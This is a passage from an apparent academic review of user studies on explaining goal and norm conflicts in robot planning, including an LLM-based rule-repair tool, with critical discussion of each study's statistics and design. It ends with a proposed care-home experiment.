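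Fouilhé and colleagues made a more drastic change by letting people ask about conflicts in conversation, in their own words. Language models translated each question into a formal query, an ordinary program worked out the answer from the conflicts and correction sets, and another language model put the answer into English. The comparison group chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers. Both groups had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, a task with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts.

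| | Fixed questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average points, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached 27 points | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 min | 13.9 min |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in points was not significant. People in the conversation group asked half as many questions, but one question could lead to several queries. For example, "Can I add any other goals?" makes the program check every goal that is still open. The group asked an average of 11.4 questions, which led to about 42 queries. They also rated the explanations significantly higher on the two questionnaire items about helpfulness.

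Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the other group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues interpret this as a sign that conversation helps those who use it. Keen participants may have both asked more questions and planned better, but that wouldn't explain why the other group didn't show the same pattern.

Lay people in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the program suggested some, and participants chose 62 per cent of their questions from the suggestions. By far the most common kind of question was whether another goal could still be added. This may reflect the suggestions, but it is also a natural question for someone trying to collect points. A nurse who finds the robot waiting at the dock is more likely to ask first why it is waiting.

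The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that GPT-4.1-mini, a now outdated model, had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether the final English answers accurately described the conflicts behind them. This makes high helpfulness ratings hard to interpret, because a fluent summary that leaves out a conflict could seem as helpful as a complete one.

### Repairing rules with a language model

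A language model can also explain conflicts to the people who write the rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes one such tool, SLEEC-LLM, which works with the checker that compares SLEEC rules in pairs. In one example, a robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, but another rule forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The checker's counterexample consists of the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of "tocks", each standing for one unit of time. The rules conflict over the call for support, but the counterexample doesn't include it, so the reader has to notice that it is missing.

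SLEEC-LLM gives a language model the rules, their translation into process algebra, the counterexample and a description of the system in English. The model returns the names of the two rules, a scenario in which they clash, the type of error and two suggested repairs, with reasons.

Two groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on two sets of four rules that contained deliberate faults. The paper calls the groups small but doesn't give the number of people. One group repaired the rules for the home-help robot ALMI with the language model, then those for the forest drone ASPEN without it. The other group used the model for ASPEN but not for ALMI. Each task had a 25-minute limit. The last column shows how many times a group submitted its rules to the checker.

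| Rules | Language model | Time | Resolved | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | no | ran out | 2 of 4 | 6 |
| ASPEN | no | ran out | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| ALMI | yes | 12.5 min | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| ASPEN | yes | 25 min | 4 of 4 | 6 |

An appendix puts the reduction in average time per repair at 63 per cent. This matches the table, where eight repairs with the model took 37.5 minutes, or 4.7 minutes each, and four without it took 50 minutes, or 12.5 each. But the percentage comes from only four runs, and in one of them the group with the model needed the full 25 minutes. Both groups also worked with the model first, so they may have been tired when they worked without it, but they had also had more practice by then, which should have made the second task easier.

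The participants said they found the explanations helpful and felt more confident, though some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors. Kleijwegt and colleagues counted a repair as successful when the checker stopped reporting the conflict. Deleting the rule that requires the robot to call for help after a fall would also count as a success by this measure. A fair test of such a tool would have someone else judge whether a care home should adopt the repaired rules.

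### Which explanations people prefer and trust

When an explanation isn't meant to lead to a repair, researchers have mostly evaluated it by asking people for their opinion. Sreedharan and colleagues did this for their method, which names a milestone that the robot can't reach. Participants read a dialogue in which Bob presents a complicated plan for delivering a package by truck and train, and Alice asks why he doesn't send it by air. Bob can name the unreachable milestone by replying that the trucks have too little fuel to get the package to the airport. He can also describe one or more plans that fail before the package gets there.

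Of the 39 valid participants in the first study, 20 chose the milestone alone, 17 chose the milestone with one failed plan, and only two chose three failed plans without the milestone. This is good evidence that people don't want a list of failed plans.

In the second study, 60 people gave valid answers when asked to choose between three explanations, which were the milestone, the milestone with one failed plan, and the failed plan alone. About 75 per cent chose an explanation that included the milestone, and 44 per cent chose the milestone with the plan. Two of the three options included the milestone, so random choices would have included it 67 per cent of the time. With 60 people, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 67 and 75 per cent.

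These participants also had an advantage over the nurse, because they could read all three explanations before choosing one. Someone who has just read about three failed plans may prefer the short version because it sums up what they now know. To find out whether the short version is enough by itself, researchers would have to show each person only one explanation and then ask them questions about the problem.

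Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, did show each participant only one style of explanation. They used dialogues with the shopping robot that can afford the glasses or the watch but not both. The 89 participants each read five transcripts in one of three styles:

- The full style puts the rules and the comparison into ordinary English. The robot explains, for example, that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.
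- The vague style gives only the type of reason, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules."
- The literal style has the same content as the full one but inserts the formulas almost word for word, as in "always not leave the store and holding the glasses and not bought the glasses".

Participants then rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The full style scored significantly higher than both others on the first two statements. On trust, it scored significantly higher than the literal style (p = 0.004), but its advantage over the vague style missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.060). The paper's discussion nevertheless presents both differences as confirmed.

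The poor ratings for the literal style fit the results on reading LTL. The literal and full styles had the same content, so the wording must account for the difference in ratings. A robot that recites its formulas could easily get better ratings by rewording them.

The ratings are weaker evidence about the algorithm that works out the explanations, which Kasenberg and colleagues leave to a separate paper. They see the comparison with the vague style as some evidence for their method of choosing the content, and it does suggest that people like to hear which rules were involved. But the researchers wrote the vague replies by hand, and no participant compared the algorithm's choice of facts with another equally detailed one. Nobody checked, either, whether people who said they understood the robot could predict what it would do next.

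The transcripts included the question of why the robot didn't buy everything. In the full style, the robot replied only that this was impossible, and its reply in the vague style was much the same. The published results don't separate this case from the other dialogues.

### When the robot breaks a moral norm

In these user studies, only the shopping robot has to defend its conduct under a moral rule, and it obeys that rule by leaving part of its errand undone rather than stealing. Participants never judged a robot that had to do something wrong whatever it chose, such as a care robot that enters an occupied bedroom to deliver medicine.

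The planning studies are further from this. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier workshop report by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues on the first of these studies, lists the 13 goals of the parent's afternoon. They include shopping and bringing the children home, and the only prohibition is that grandma and a friend must not be in the car together. Participants who gave up a goal lost points but wronged nobody.

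The experts who used SLEEC-LLM worked with moral rules, but they could rewrite a rule until the conflict disappeared. A resident who finds a robot in the bedroom at night can't rewrite its rules, and neither can a nurse who has to explain the visit to the family. Most of the studies measured how well people chose among goals, how fast they repaired rules, or which explanation they liked. None tested whether a bystander could understand why the robot had to break a norm.

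Researchers could test this with the care home example. They could tell one group of nurses only that no plan obeyed all the norms, tell a second group which norms clashed, and tell a third group which norms clashed and that the floor was wet and the bedroom occupied. A fourth group would hear the robot explain why it chose its plan over the next best one. Each nurse would then say what the robot could have done if the corridor had been dry, and whether lifting the ban on occupied bedrooms would have been enough for it to obey all the other norms. Both questions have definite answers, which depend on the remaining clash between n1 and n5.

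The researchers would need to ask separately whether the nurse accepts what the robot did. She might understand the conflict and still think the home gave its residents' privacy too little weight.
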